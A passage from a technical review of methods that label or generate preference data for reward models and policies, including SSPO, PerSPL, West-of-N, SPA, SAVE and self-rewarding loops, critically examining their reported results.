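Semi-supervised preference optimisation (SSPO), which Lee and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, labels single responses while training a policy. It has no separate reward model. The reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities:

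r(x, y) = (β / |y|) log π(y|x),

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens and β is a constant. SimPO uses the same reward for labelled pairs. To handle a single response, Lee and colleagues imagine a partner whose reward lies exactly at a threshold δ. A response above δ beats its imaginary partner and counts as good, while one below δ counts as bad.

Their theorem gives conditions under which a threshold separates all the preferred responses in the labelled data from all the rejected ones. It assumes that the rewards of each group are independent draws from a distribution with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that the preferred group has the higher mean. Write μ_w and μ_l for the two means, σ_w and σ_l for the spreads, and n for the number of labelled pairs. Place the threshold at δ = μ_l + t₁ = μ_w − t₂. If

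n · [exp(−t₁² / 2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂² / 2σ_w²)] ≤ α,

then δ separates the two groups with probability at least 1 − α. The proof bounds the chance that any one reward falls on the wrong side and adds these chances together.

The condition is very demanding. If both groups have spread σ and the threshold lies halfway between the means, it becomes

μ_w − μ_l ≥ σ √(8 log(2n / α)).

With 611 labelled pairs and α = 0.05, the means must be nine standard deviations apart. If a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and its scores are normal and independent, its means are only 0.74 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them mislabels 36% of single responses. Lee and colleagues call the theorem a conceptual foundation for cases in which the model already separates good responses from bad ones. It offers little reassurance about a weak seed model, and it covers only the labelled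 responses, not the pool.

In practice, SSPO estimates the threshold from each batch of labelled pairs. It places a small bell curve on every reward and adds the curves up, separately for preferred and rejected responses, which gives two smooth densities. It then searches for the threshold with the lowest estimated error,

P(good) × share of preferred rewards below δ + P(bad) × share of rejected rewards above δ.

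Lee and colleagues set both probabilities to one half. A moving average smooths out differences between batches by giving 95% of the weight to the previous threshold and 5% to the new one.

SSPO standardises rewards by their overall mean and spread, but it doesn't centre them by prompt. A prompt with a predictable answer will tend to produce responses with high average log-probabilities, so some responses may pass the threshold because of the prompt. SSPO also takes its threshold from UltraFeedback and applies it to UltraChat. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that raw-score thresholds transfer badly between datasets. For five of six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2.

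SSPO labels every response, even one just above the threshold δ. The loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a response labeled good and −log σ(δ − r) for one labeled bad. The slope of the loss has magnitude 0.5 at the threshold and only 0.05 three units away, so the most doubtful labels have the strongest effect on the model. Lee and colleagues describe the signal as strong for responses far above the threshold, but their formula implies that it is weak there.

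The total loss combines the labelled pairs and the single responses:

γ × pair loss + (1 − γ) × single-response loss.

The weight γ starts at 1 and decays exponentially, so the policy learns mostly from human labels at first. With a decay rate of 0.001, one of the values Lee and colleagues used, the weight halves after 693 steps. It cannot fall below the labelled share of the data, which is 2.9% for 611 pairs and 20,786 single responses. A constant weight of 0.5 did nearly as well as this schedule, with 26.0% compared to 26.7% in one setting and 29.3% compared to 30.0% in another, although Lee and colleagues call the schedule crucial.

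### How much the pseudo-labels add

Lee and colleagues first tried SSPO on an artificial task in which the shorter of two words is always the better response. With 1,000 unlabelled words and ten labelled pairs, SSPO was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the best alternative. With 1,000 labelled pairs, it no longer had an advantage. They also report that SSPO was right 75.7% of the time with ten pairs when half the labels were flipped. Such labels carry no information about which word is better, so something else must explain this result, perhaps chance or the choice of training settings.

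The main experiments train Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback pairs and, for some methods, on the 20,786 UltraChat responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. In SPA, the policy generates and labels its own pairs. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on the UltraChat responses, with no pseudo-labels.

| Method | UltraChat responses | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs | 61,135 pairs |
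|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 17.0% | 18.0% | – |
| SimPO | No | 13.2% | 18.1% | – |
| SPA | No | 18.2% | 19.1% | 26.2% |
| DPO + imitation | Yes | 26.5% | 29.5% | – |
| SimPO + imitation | Yes | 25.1% | 27.3% | – |
| SSPO | Yes | 26.7% | 30.0% | 32.4% |

SSPO with 611 labelled pairs slightly outscored SPA with all 61,135, mostly because of plain imitation. With 611 pairs, adding imitation to DPO raised its win rate by 9.5 points, and SSPO scored only 0.2 points higher than that combination. With 6,113 pairs, SSPO led it by 0.5 points.

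SimPO with imitation is arguably the fairer control, because SSPO uses SimPO's loss on the labelled pairs. SSPO scored 1.6 and 2.7 points higher than that control, so the pseudo-labels may help. Lee and colleagues attribute SSPO's advantage directly to its pseudo-labelling, but their own comparison supports at most a small contribution. They report only one figure for each setting, so differences of this size are hard to tell from chance.

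The same caution applies to the comparison on the full dataset, where SSPO reached 32.4% and SPA 26.2%. SSPO had the extra UltraChat responses and SPA did not, and there is no result for DPO or SimPO with imitation at that size. One case study is also consistent with imitation. Asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO policy wrote a list of supplies followed by numbered steps, much like an UltraChat answer to a similar request, and a policy could learn that format just by copying.

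Results for other base models were less dramatic. With 611 pairs, SSPO brought Llama3-8B to 14.8%, just below SSRM's 14.9%. With 6,113 pairs it reached 20.7%, four points above the best alternative. On MT-Bench, SSPO and the better baselines scored almost the same.

### PerSPL and individual users

PerSPL trains a reward model whose scores depend on the user as well as the prompt and response, so the same unlabelled response can get opposite pseudo-labels for two users. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, represents each response as 4,096 numbers, and its weights stay frozen. PerSPL learns a few rules for scoring responses from these numbers, and all users share the rules. Each user's score is a weighted average of the scores from two or five rules, depending on the dataset.

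1. Train the shared rules and the users' weights on the labelled pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.01 times the centring penalty.
2. For each user, fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities of being preferred. This step uses only the user's own labels.
3. Score responses from the shared pool for each user. Mark a response good if its probability exceeds a threshold τ, which ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 across the datasets, and bad if its probability is below 1 − τ. Abstain on the rest.
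4. Reset the shared rules and weights to random values and train them again, with 60% to 80% of the weight on the human labels and the rest on the pseudo-labels. The centring penalty stays.
5. Return to step 2.

The curve in step 2 comes from isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. Suppose a user has labelled two pairs. The preferred responses score 0.5 and −0.1, and the rejected ones −0.4 and 0.2. With 1 for preferred and 0 for rejected, the labels in ascending order of score are 0, 1, 0, 1. The middle two are out of order, so the procedure replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. An unlabelled response that scores 0.1 gets a probability of 0.5 and no pseudo-label, while one that scores 0.6 gets a probability of 1 and counts as good.

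A probability of 1 is far too confident for a curve fitted to two pairs. Users in the experiments had more pairs, but some simulated users had only nine and some real users only twelve. The curve is also fitted to the same pairs that trained the model, which the model usually separates better than new ones. Setting some pairs aside for the curve would help, but would leave fewer for training.

Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on four datasets against seven other methods. "Seen" users take part in the joint training, while "unseen" users arrive later with 9 to 50 labelled pairs each, and PerSPL fits only their personal weights. The strongest alternative is either LoRe, which uses the same kind of model, or MRM, the method from *One Adapts to Any*. All figures are accuracies on held-out pairs, averaged over five runs.

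| Dataset | Labelled pairs per seen user | Best alternative, seen | PerSPL, seen | Best alternative, unseen | PerSPL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 25 | 81.3% (LoRe) | 83.0% | 78.4% (LoRe) | 81.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 45 | 94.6% (LoRe) | 95.7% | 94.0% (LoRe) | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 50 | 70.7% (MRM) | 71.6% | 70.9% (MRM) | 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 100 | 70.0% (MRM) | 70.7% | 69.8% (MRM) | 70.1% |
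| Reddit summaries | 150 | 70.0% (MRM) | 70.9% | 69.6% (MRM) | 70.3% |

PerSPL came first in every column, but most of its leads are around one point. Its largest leads are on Chatbot Arena, which records real people's choices between chatbots. That test has only 571 comparisons from 38 users, so the overall lead of 2.2 points is about a dozen comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2 already scored 80.3% on the seen users there without any personal labels.

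The leads also didn't depend much on how scarce the labels were. On HelpSteer2, PerSPL stayed 0.8 to 1.1 points ahead of MRM as the number of labels per seen user rose from 50 to 200. The lead grew from 0.8 to 1.3 points when new users supplied 50 labels instead of 10.

### What happens without centring

Xu and colleagues switched the pseudo-labels and the centring penalty on and off separately to isolate the effect of self-training. These are the accuracies for seen users. In the second HelpSteer2 column, the simulated users' tastes differ more.

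| Training | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, more diverse | Reddit, 100 labels | Reddit, 150 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 65.4% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| Human labels and centring | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Human labels and pseudo-labels | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| All three | 71.6% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. Centring alone made almost no difference, as expected if it changes only how scores compare across prompts. This is strong evidence that self-training on single responses can seriously reduce accuracy when scores aren't comparable across prompts.

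It is less clear how centring prevents the damage. In a separate check on models trained without pseudo-labels, Xu and colleagues measured the precision of the most confident 10% of candidate labels. Centring raised it by 2.2 points on HelpSteer2. On Reddit, where self-training without centring did the most harm, a similar measure fell by 1.2 ± 3.7 points. Perhaps centring improves the less confident labels there, or keeps later rounds stable. Counting wrong pseudo-labels in every round of the full method would help settle this.

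For unseen users, pseudo-labels added little even with centring. The gains in the four settings were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.0 points, and only the 0.6-point gain had an uncertainty interval that excluded zero. Much of PerSPL's lead for new users must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the shared scoring rules.

Abstention mattered surprisingly little. Lowering τ to 0.5, which gives nearly every response a label, reduced accuracy on the more diverse version of HelpSteer2 by just 0.19 points. For pairs, He and colleagues relied on the confidence threshold to limit errors. With single responses, the centring penalty seems much more important, though a model with so few adjustable weights per user may also be less able to fit bad labels.

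Xu and colleagues then flipped a share of the human labels on the same version of HelpSteer2. PerSPL stayed ahead of MRM throughout, by 5.1 points with 40% of the labels flipped and 6.7 points with 50%. The 6.7-point lead shouldn't count as evidence of better learning from noisy labels, because labels with 50% flipped contain no information about what a user likes. PerSPL may have led there because it makes better use of what the frozen Skywork network had already learned.

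### Simulated users and unfamiliar generators

Only the Reddit and Chatbot Arena experiments use real users' preferences. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, and in HelpSteer2, each is a weighted mix of five rated qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. PerSPL also represents a user as a weighted mix of scoring rules, so these simulated users suit it unusually well. Real users' tastes may depend on the topic or change over time.

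The frozen Skywork network also matters because it already predicts general preferences, so the model only has to learn from each user's 25 labels how that person differs from everyone else. In a field without a good general reward model, it would have to learn much more from the same number of labels. Xu and colleagues don't test this case, or whether the results would hold if they trained the whole network.

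The PerSPL comparison leaves out SSRM, SPA and SSPO because they learn one set of preferences for everybody, but it includes an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which has the same limitation. Replacing PerSPL's personal curves with a single threshold like SSPO's would show how much the personal calibration contributes. The response pool is also easier than a fine-tuning collection. It came from comparison datasets with the labels removed, so it contains rejected responses as well as preferred ones, whereas a fine-tuning collection consists mostly of answers that somebody thought worth imitating.

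One experiment does change which models the pool comes from. The labelled pairs from PersonalLLM contain responses from six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Xu and colleagues replaced a growing share of the pool with responses from two other models, Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo. They also flipped 20% of the human labels, because accuracy on the clean data was already close to its maximum. Without pseudo-labels, the model scored 81.5%. Adding pseudo-labels raised this by 3.21 points when the pool came from the same six models, by 2.14 when half of it came from the other two, and by 0.66 when all of it did.

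The average of 0.66 combines different results for the two groups of users. Accuracy for seen users still rose from 80.3% to 81.9%, but for unseen users it fell from 82.7% to 82.5%. The drop is too small to prove harm, but the gain for unseen users had disappeared. The pool differed only mildly from the labelled pairs, since all eight generators were general-purpose chatbots of about the same period answering the same kind of prompt. A pool of medical notes or legal letters would differ far more.

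## Experiments in which the training pairs are generated

PerSPL lost most of its gain when its pool came from unfamiliar chatbots. Ordinary reward models face a similar shift, because the policy they score keeps changing. A reward model might learn from brief answers by older chatbots and then have to score a policy that writes long answers full of headings. Its mistakes in scoring those long answers do the most damage, because the policy learns from those scores.

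Developers can collect new human comparisons each time the policy changes, as the Llama 2 team did, but they pay for annotation every time. Having the current policy generate the pairs costs less and keeps the training data close to what the reward model will score. Pace and colleagues checked how close the data was for summaries of Reddit posts. Their policy was orders of magnitude more likely to produce the responses they had sampled from it than the responses in the human-labelled pairs.

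New responses don't come with labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) sorts reward methods by where the reward comes from. The source matters for labels too, because it determines which mistakes can enter the training data.

### West-of-N in practice

In West-of-N, a preference model supplies the labels. Pace and colleagues set aside half of the labelled pairs in each of three datasets (Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback).

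1. Train a base model on that half. It reads two responses together and picks one.
2. Sample 64 responses from the policy for each prompt in the other half.
3. Hold an elimination tournament. After 32 random pairings, the winners play each other until one remains, and so do the losers. This takes 94 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 2,016.
4. Pair the overall winner with the overall loser. Optionally, drop pairs in which the base model has low confidence or which the policy was unlikely to write.
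5. Train a reward model that scores single responses on an equal mix of original and generated pairs.

The table gives the results for Reddit summaries. The last column shows how often the sample that the reward model scored highest out of 64 beat a single sample, according to a separate preference model that Pace and colleagues trained on held-out human comparisons.

| Training pairs | Accuracy, all human pairs | Accuracy, high-confidence human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
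|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random samples | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best sample and a random one | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus best and worst samples | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Across the datasets, accuracy rose by up to about 2.3 points. Pace and colleagues compare this with a gain of about one point from doubling the human data, a figure they take from earlier work on summaries. They also trained reward models on all the human pairs and report that West-of-N did as well or better. They suggest that the extra human pairs help less because the policy rarely generates responses like those in the pairs.

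Some of West-of-N's gain may instead come from using a more accurate kind of model as the base model. Models that read both responses together are often more accurate than models that score each one separately, and Pace and colleagues found larger gains with a pairwise base model than with a scoring one. The base model was right on 72.5% of the held-out summary pairs, the same accuracy that the new reward model reached.

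West-of-N also did better in the downstream tests. GPT-4 compared policies trained with PPO on Reddit summaries and preferred the West-of-N policy to the one trained with all the human pairs. No people judged these policies, and the separate preference model agreed with only about 71% of human choices on summaries.

Dropping low-confidence pairs raised both accuracy and the best-of-64 win rate. Dropping the pairs that the policy was least likely to write improved accuracy less, but the resulting reward model picked better responses. Pace and colleagues chose the cut-offs on validation data, which again requires some labels.

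They also ran several rounds on the summaries, each time sampling from the newly trained policy and using the latest reward model as the next base model. The accuracy gain on human pairs shrank, while the best-of-N responses kept improving. Pace and colleagues conclude that the reward model was adapting to the responses it would score. That is plausible, since the human pairs contain responses that the policy no longer generates. But drift would also reduce agreement with people, and the evidence against drift comes from models acting as judges. A few hundred human comparisons of the latest policy's responses would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

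### Extreme pairs and fine distinctions

A policy that has already improved writes mostly decent responses, so its reward model has to rank responses of similar quality. Ranking the best response against the worst is much easier. Once the reward margin on such a pair reaches 4, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss has a magnitude of only 0.02, compared with 0.45 at a margin of 0.2. Obvious pairs therefore soon add little to training. They can still help the model rank similar responses if the same features matter in both cases, such as whether a summary gets a fact wrong.

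The Reddit results suggest that generated pairs help. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on the high-confidence human pairs and 1.6 points on all pairs, so the gain wasn't confined to easy cases. But the human half of the training mix contained close comparisons, which may have preserved the model's ability to make them.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) got worse results from extreme selection. They repeatedly sampled 16 responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained the same reward model on these pairs. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks stayed at 76.0 with one policy and rose to 76.1 with another.

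In one of their examples, a prompt asked for the topic of a passage about early colour films. The highest-scoring answer was "Color motion-picture photography", at 7.719, and the lowest was "Color cinematography", at 7.469. Both are correct, but the method treats the first as better and trains the reward model to widen the gap between their scores, which can only teach it to prefer certain wording.

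The two answers have the highest and lowest scores, but those scores differ by only 0.25, which corresponds to a preference probability of 56%, so a confidence filter would probably have removed the pair. The experiment also left out the human pairs that make up half of the West-of-N mix. It is good evidence against pairing the highest- and lowest-scored answers without filtering, but weaker evidence against West-of-N with its filters.

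### Labels from the policy's implicit reward

*Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses no separate reward model. It starts with a Mistral-7B policy fine-tuned to follow instructions and trains it with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback. The policy then generates two responses to each new prompt and labels them with its own DPO score, β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π is the latest policy and π₀ is the model before any preference training. The winner is the response whose probability has grown by the larger factor. Suppose preference training has raised the log-probability of response a by 12 and that of response b by 4. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.8, which gives a 69% probability that a is preferred. SPA uses the hard label, that a wins, to train the policy with DPO. It runs three rounds of this, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts.

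Dividing by π₀ separates the effect of training on the labels from how probable a response already was under the initial policy. Kim and colleagues tested this by starting from the same first-round policy and changing only the labelling rule for the second round. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 15.1% with π₀ as the reference, 13.7% with the previous round's policy as the reference, and 12.8% with no reference. Labels from PairRM, the small external reward model, gave 13.6%.

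Kim and colleagues argue that PairRM falls behind because it stays fixed while the policy's responses move away from its training data. In the full runs, the gap between the two methods was small after the first round and clear after the second, as expected if this explanation is right. However, a reward model that simply made more mistakes could also fall further behind each round. Testing PairRM on human-labelled responses from each round would distinguish between the two explanations.

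To limit the damage from wrong labels, SPA also softens the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence from 1 to 0.9. The policy that checks the labels is a further-trained version of the one that assigned them, so Kim and colleagues check with an extrapolated version instead. They take the change in each possible next token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) since the start of the round and extend it by a half, a quarter or an eighth, depending on the round. This is meant to imitate a policy that has trained for longer, and it needs no extra computation by the language model.

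The correction raised SPA's length-controlled win rate modestly, from 14.4% to 14.7% with softened labels alone and to 15.4% with extrapolation as well. It is also unlikely to catch systematic errors. If training is already moving the policy towards longer responses, the extrapolated policy will favour them even more, and labels biased towards length will look more reliable.

### How much of SPA's gain is length

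After correcting for length, SPA had a win rate of 15.4%, compared with 9.0% for DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs alone and 11.8% for Zephyr-7B-β, which has the same base model but used all the UltraFeedback labels. Without the correction, SPA's gain over DPO was about twice as large, from 7.7% to 21.1%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the uncorrected win rate rose from 25.4% to 34.8%, but the corrected one rose only from 24.2% to 25.0%, so nearly all of that improvement seems to reflect GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

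The labelling rule may explain this. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a long response can build up a larger total change than a short one of the same quality. Kim and colleagues mention concurrent work that focuses on controlling length.

Later rounds may have made this worse. With Mistral-7B, the uncorrected win rate rose from 19.9% after two rounds to 21.1% after three, while the corrected rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. The drop could be due to chance, since the corrected rate after two rounds ranged from 13.8% to 16.4% across three random choices of labelled pairs.

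SPA's gain also depends on how much the policy has learned before it starts labelling. After two rounds, SPA raised the corrected win rate by 2.5 points with 0.8% of the labels, 4.7 with 1.7%, and 7.2 with 3.3%. Using 10% of the labels gave about the same gain as 3.3%. These labels come from GPT-4, and AlpacaEval also uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, so agreement with people remains largely untested.

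### SAVE and a reference level for each prompt

SAVE, proposed by Wang, Wu and colleagues, compares each response with a reference level for its prompt instead of with one other response. This level, V(x), is the average score that the current policy's responses to prompt x should receive. The value head, a small additional output of the reward model, estimates V(x) from the prompt alone. Subtracting V(x) from the response's score should cancel the offsets between prompts that cause problems for single-response methods.

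Each training step works as follows.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them.
2. SAVE subtracts V(x) from each score. Responses above zero count as good and those below as bad.
3. Early in training, SAVE discards responses within about 1.1 points of V(x). This margin shrinks to zero halfway through the run. SAVE also skips any prompt whose remaining responses are all good or all bad.
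4. The reward model trains to move good responses further above V(x) and bad ones further below it, while the value head trains towards the average score of the 16 responses.
5. The updated reward model rescores the responses, and the policy trains on the new scores.

For n good responses, the loss is

−(1/n) Σ log[exp(r(y)) / (exp(V) + Σ exp(r(y′)))],

where both sums run over the good responses. The slope with respect to one response's score is that response's share of the denominator minus 1/n. In the film example, V was 5.375, so both answers count as good. If they were the only good responses, their shares would be 0.42 and 0.53. Since 1/n is 0.5, training would raise the lower score and reduce the higher one. That is right for two equally good answers, but it would also shrink a real difference in quality between them.

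The example works only because V is badly wrong. The two answers had the highest and lowest scores in their group, so the group's average must lie between 7.469 and 7.719, more than two points above V. An accurate value head would put V between their scores, and SAVE would then discard both answers early in training or label one good and the other bad later. The method may therefore benefit from a rough estimate of how responses to similar prompts usually score.

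Replacing V with the group's actual average lowered accuracy by about seven points, which supports this reading. Unless all the scores are equal, some responses always fall above that average and others below it. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, with two different policies writing the responses.

| Training of the reward model | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
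| None beyond the starting model | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest against lowest score | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group average as the reference level | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

SAVE outperforms further training on existing pairs by 0.3 or 0.9 points. With two other reinforcement learning algorithms, SAVE averaged between 76.4 and 76.8, so the best result may be partly due to chance. On PPE Preference, the benchmark that measures agreement with preferences rather than correctness, accuracy fell from 68.4 to 67.5 with the smaller policy and rose by 0.2 points with the larger one.

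Wang, Wu and colleagues explain the benefit of on-policy responses with a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, training the policy for higher reward also produces harder examples for the reward model. Two of these conditions are that each policy update increases the reward model's squared error on the policy's responses and that SAVE's training loss rises with that error, so the proof assumes most of what it is supposed to explain.

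On-policy sampling also doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. It brings responses that the model overrates into the training data, but the same model labels them. For example, if the reward model overrates empty flattery and the policy starts to produce it, a flattering response scores above V, so SAVE labels it good and trains the reward model to keep scoring it above V.

Training against the improved reward model did produce better policies. A new Qwen3-4B policy trained this way won 33.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of difficult instructions, compared with 30.2% for a policy trained against a fixed reward model. The policy had scored 31.9% before this training, so nearly half of the difference comes from the drop in score under the fixed reward model. A language model also judged these comparisons, and Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments would be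 stronger evidence.

The experiment doesn't test the case where labels are scarce either. SAVE started from a Skywork reward model, and according to *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, that series was trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. Wang, Wu and colleagues don't test a weak seed model, which would mark more responses incorrectly.

### Answers to an altered question

Another way to avoid a model's mistaken preferences is to construct a pair so that the better response is known in advance. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) have a language model answer an instruction, then write a related but different instruction and answer that one well. The second answer should be a poor response to the original instruction, just as a good recipe for poached eggs is a poor response to someone who asks how to boil an egg.

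"Self-Taught Evaluators" built its training pairs from 20,582 instructions written by real users, and used them to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. The current judge produces 15 judgments for each pair. The method randomly keeps one of the judgments that agree with the label the pair was constructed to have, and discards the pair if none agree. Each round trains the original model afresh on judgments from the latest judge.

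The table compares this with training on human labels from HelpSteer2. The last two columns show agreement with human judgments on HelpSteer2's validation pairs and on MT-Bench.

| Judge | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Reasoning | HelpSteer2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.4 | 58.9 | 78.5 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Constructed labels, one round | 83.9 | 69.0 | 82.6 | 68.4 | 79.0 |
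| Constructed labels, three rounds | 87.5 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 70.8 | 78.9 |
| Constructed labels, five rounds | 88.3 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 78.9 |
| Human labels, one round | 85.6 | 70.0 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Human labels, four rounds | 87.0 | 77.2 | 85.1 | – | – |

Constructed labels cost little and did slightly better than human ones on RewardBench overall. But the judge's score rose by 12.9 points on RewardBench, 5.5 on HelpSteer2 and only 1.1 on MT-Bench. Within RewardBench, Chat Hard improved most, and some of its items are built like the constructed pairs, with a rejected response that answers a slightly different instruction. The judge may therefore have become especially good at spotting answers to the wrong question. Human labels remained better for reasoning, even though all the constructed pairs came from reasoning prompts.

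The current judge can't reverse a constructed label, so its mistakes don't feed back into training the way they do with pseudo-labels. It only affects which pairs stay in the training data, and the filter is lenient. A verdict that the judge gives 10% of the time has a 79% chance of appearing at least once in 15 attempts. The filter therefore keeps most of the difficult pairs, which is useful, but also most of the wrongly labeled ones. For example, the answer to the altered instruction might be the better response to the original instruction if the other answer contains an error.

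How the bad answer is produced also affects the score. Asking the language model directly for a bad answer gave a RewardBench score of 80.7 after one round, about three points lower than altering the instruction. Human preferences still influence the method because, as Wang, Kulikov and colleagues note, it needs a capable starting model that already fits those preferences reasonably well.

### Learning from how documents continue

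Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, build training pairs from web text about mathematics, without using a model to write the responses. They cut each passage into a beginning and an ending. For each beginning, the preferred response is its own ending, and the rejected responses are the endings of the other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. They train the reward model on these with the Bradley–Terry loss and a penalty on large scores.

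During training on 11 million tokens, a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B improved its average score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, its mathematics score by up to 16.1 and its safety score by up to 5.4. These are the highest gains reached during training, compared with the same model with an untrained scoring output. They somewhat overstate the improvement because the peaks were picked using scores on the test itself.

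Cutting the text only at the ends of sentences reduced the average gain from 7.7 points to 0.8. Fan and colleagues explain that this rule discards many passages, so the remaining ones come from unrelated documents and the wrong endings are easy to reject. Removing the penalty on large scores reduced the gain to 6.4 points, and best-of-N selection on school mathematics problems eventually did worse than random choice as N grew.

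These labels are based on neither the reward model's scores nor human preferences. The true ending of a web page is labelled as better than an ending from elsewhere, even if the true ending contains a wrong calculation and the other is correct and clearer. The model therefore learns mostly whether a text fits what came before. In mathematics this overlaps with quality, because a sound next step has to follow from the previous ones. It helps much less in choosing between two relevant answers that differ in tone, honesty or how well the amount of detail suits the reader.

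The absolute scores are correspondingly low. The Llama-3.2-3B reward model scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25 on most items. The Skywork model of the same size, trained on curated preferences, scored 74.7 in the experiments of Wang, Wu and colleagues. Fan and colleagues' best model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 57.0, but its starting model was already instruction-tuned.

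Fan and colleagues then used this stronger reward model to train policies on mathematics problems. A Llama-3.2-3B policy improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, close to the 41.9% and 43.9% it reached with two Skywork reward models. But it reached 39.9% with the untrained version of the same reward model, so training the reward model on web documents accounts for only about two of the fifteen points gained.

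## Long training runs in which a model rewards itself

When the pool of responses is fixed, a wrong pseudo-label changes how the next model scores existing responses. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes and judges the responses, so a wrong judgment also changes what the model writes next, and those new responses become its next training data.

Suppose a model gives a concise answer half the time and a padded one the other half. People prefer the concise answers, but the model always rates the padded ones higher, and each round of training doubles the odds of a padded answer. After three rounds the odds are eight to one, so 89% of the answers are padded. The chance that two random answers to the same prompt include one of each kind has fallen from 50% to 20%. If the model's judgment then improved, it would have fewer of these mixed pairs to correct the mistake with, whereas a fixed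 pool of pairs would still contain all of its mixed pairs.

### A model that scores its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) starts with two sets of seed data. One contains instructions with responses that people wrote. The other trains the model to judge responses. Each judging example has a prompt to assess a response to an instruction by adding up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The target output is a written justification followed by a score out of five. The judging examples aren't strictly necessary, because a model that follows instructions can already follow a request to judge, but they improved performance.

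After this training, each round works as follows.

1. The model writes several responses to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores each response.
3. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair.
4. Training with DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which does both jobs in the following round.

Yuan and colleagues ran the original experiment on Llama 2 70B, according to *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). They found that the model got better at judging answers as well as writing them, whereas a fixed reward model can't improve its judging. They expected the gains to level off.

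Gains from self-rewarding training can nearly stop by the fourth round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding a length control and using 5,000 prompts per round. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4% and 34.9% in the first three rounds, but only to 35.5% in the fourth. The paper's own method, which also trains the model on preferences between its judgments, reached 39.4% in the fourth round, so weak judging may have caused part of the plateau.

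*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested a self-judging loop on a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through DPO. The length-controlled win rate was 20.3% after one round, 21.8% after two and 16.9% after three. The loop reused its prompts in every round, and according to the paper, new prompts might reduce the drop. Both tests again used GPT-4 as the judge, not people.

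### CREAM and agreement between successive models

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran a self-rewarding loop for five rounds with Llama-3. They focused on models with about seven billion parameters, which judged poorly when prompted for a score, and performance fell in the first round. They therefore used the same kind of implicit reward as SPA, ranking each response by how much its log-probability had risen relative to the initial model. The model first trained on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples, then wrote five responses to each of several thousand prompts per round. The best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair for DPO.

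CREAM adds a comparison with the previous model, which ranks the same five responses. Five responses make ten pairs, and Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that the two models order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by ten. The consistency rate is

C = (τ + 1) / 2,

or simply the share of pairs on which the models agree. If they agree on eight pairs out of ten, τ is 0.6 and C is 0.8.

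The method averages C over all prompts and uses this average as a soft label for each pair of best and worst responses. Training therefore moves the model's probability for the best response towards the average C instead of 1. If the average is 0.8, training stops widening the margin at 1.39.

The table shows accuracy on questions with known answers. The average covers five tests of science, common sense, social reasoning and mathematics. GSM8K is the mathematics test, and M1 is the model before any self-rewarding.

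| Llama-3 model | Plain loop, average | CREAM, average | Plain loop, GSM8K | CREAM, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
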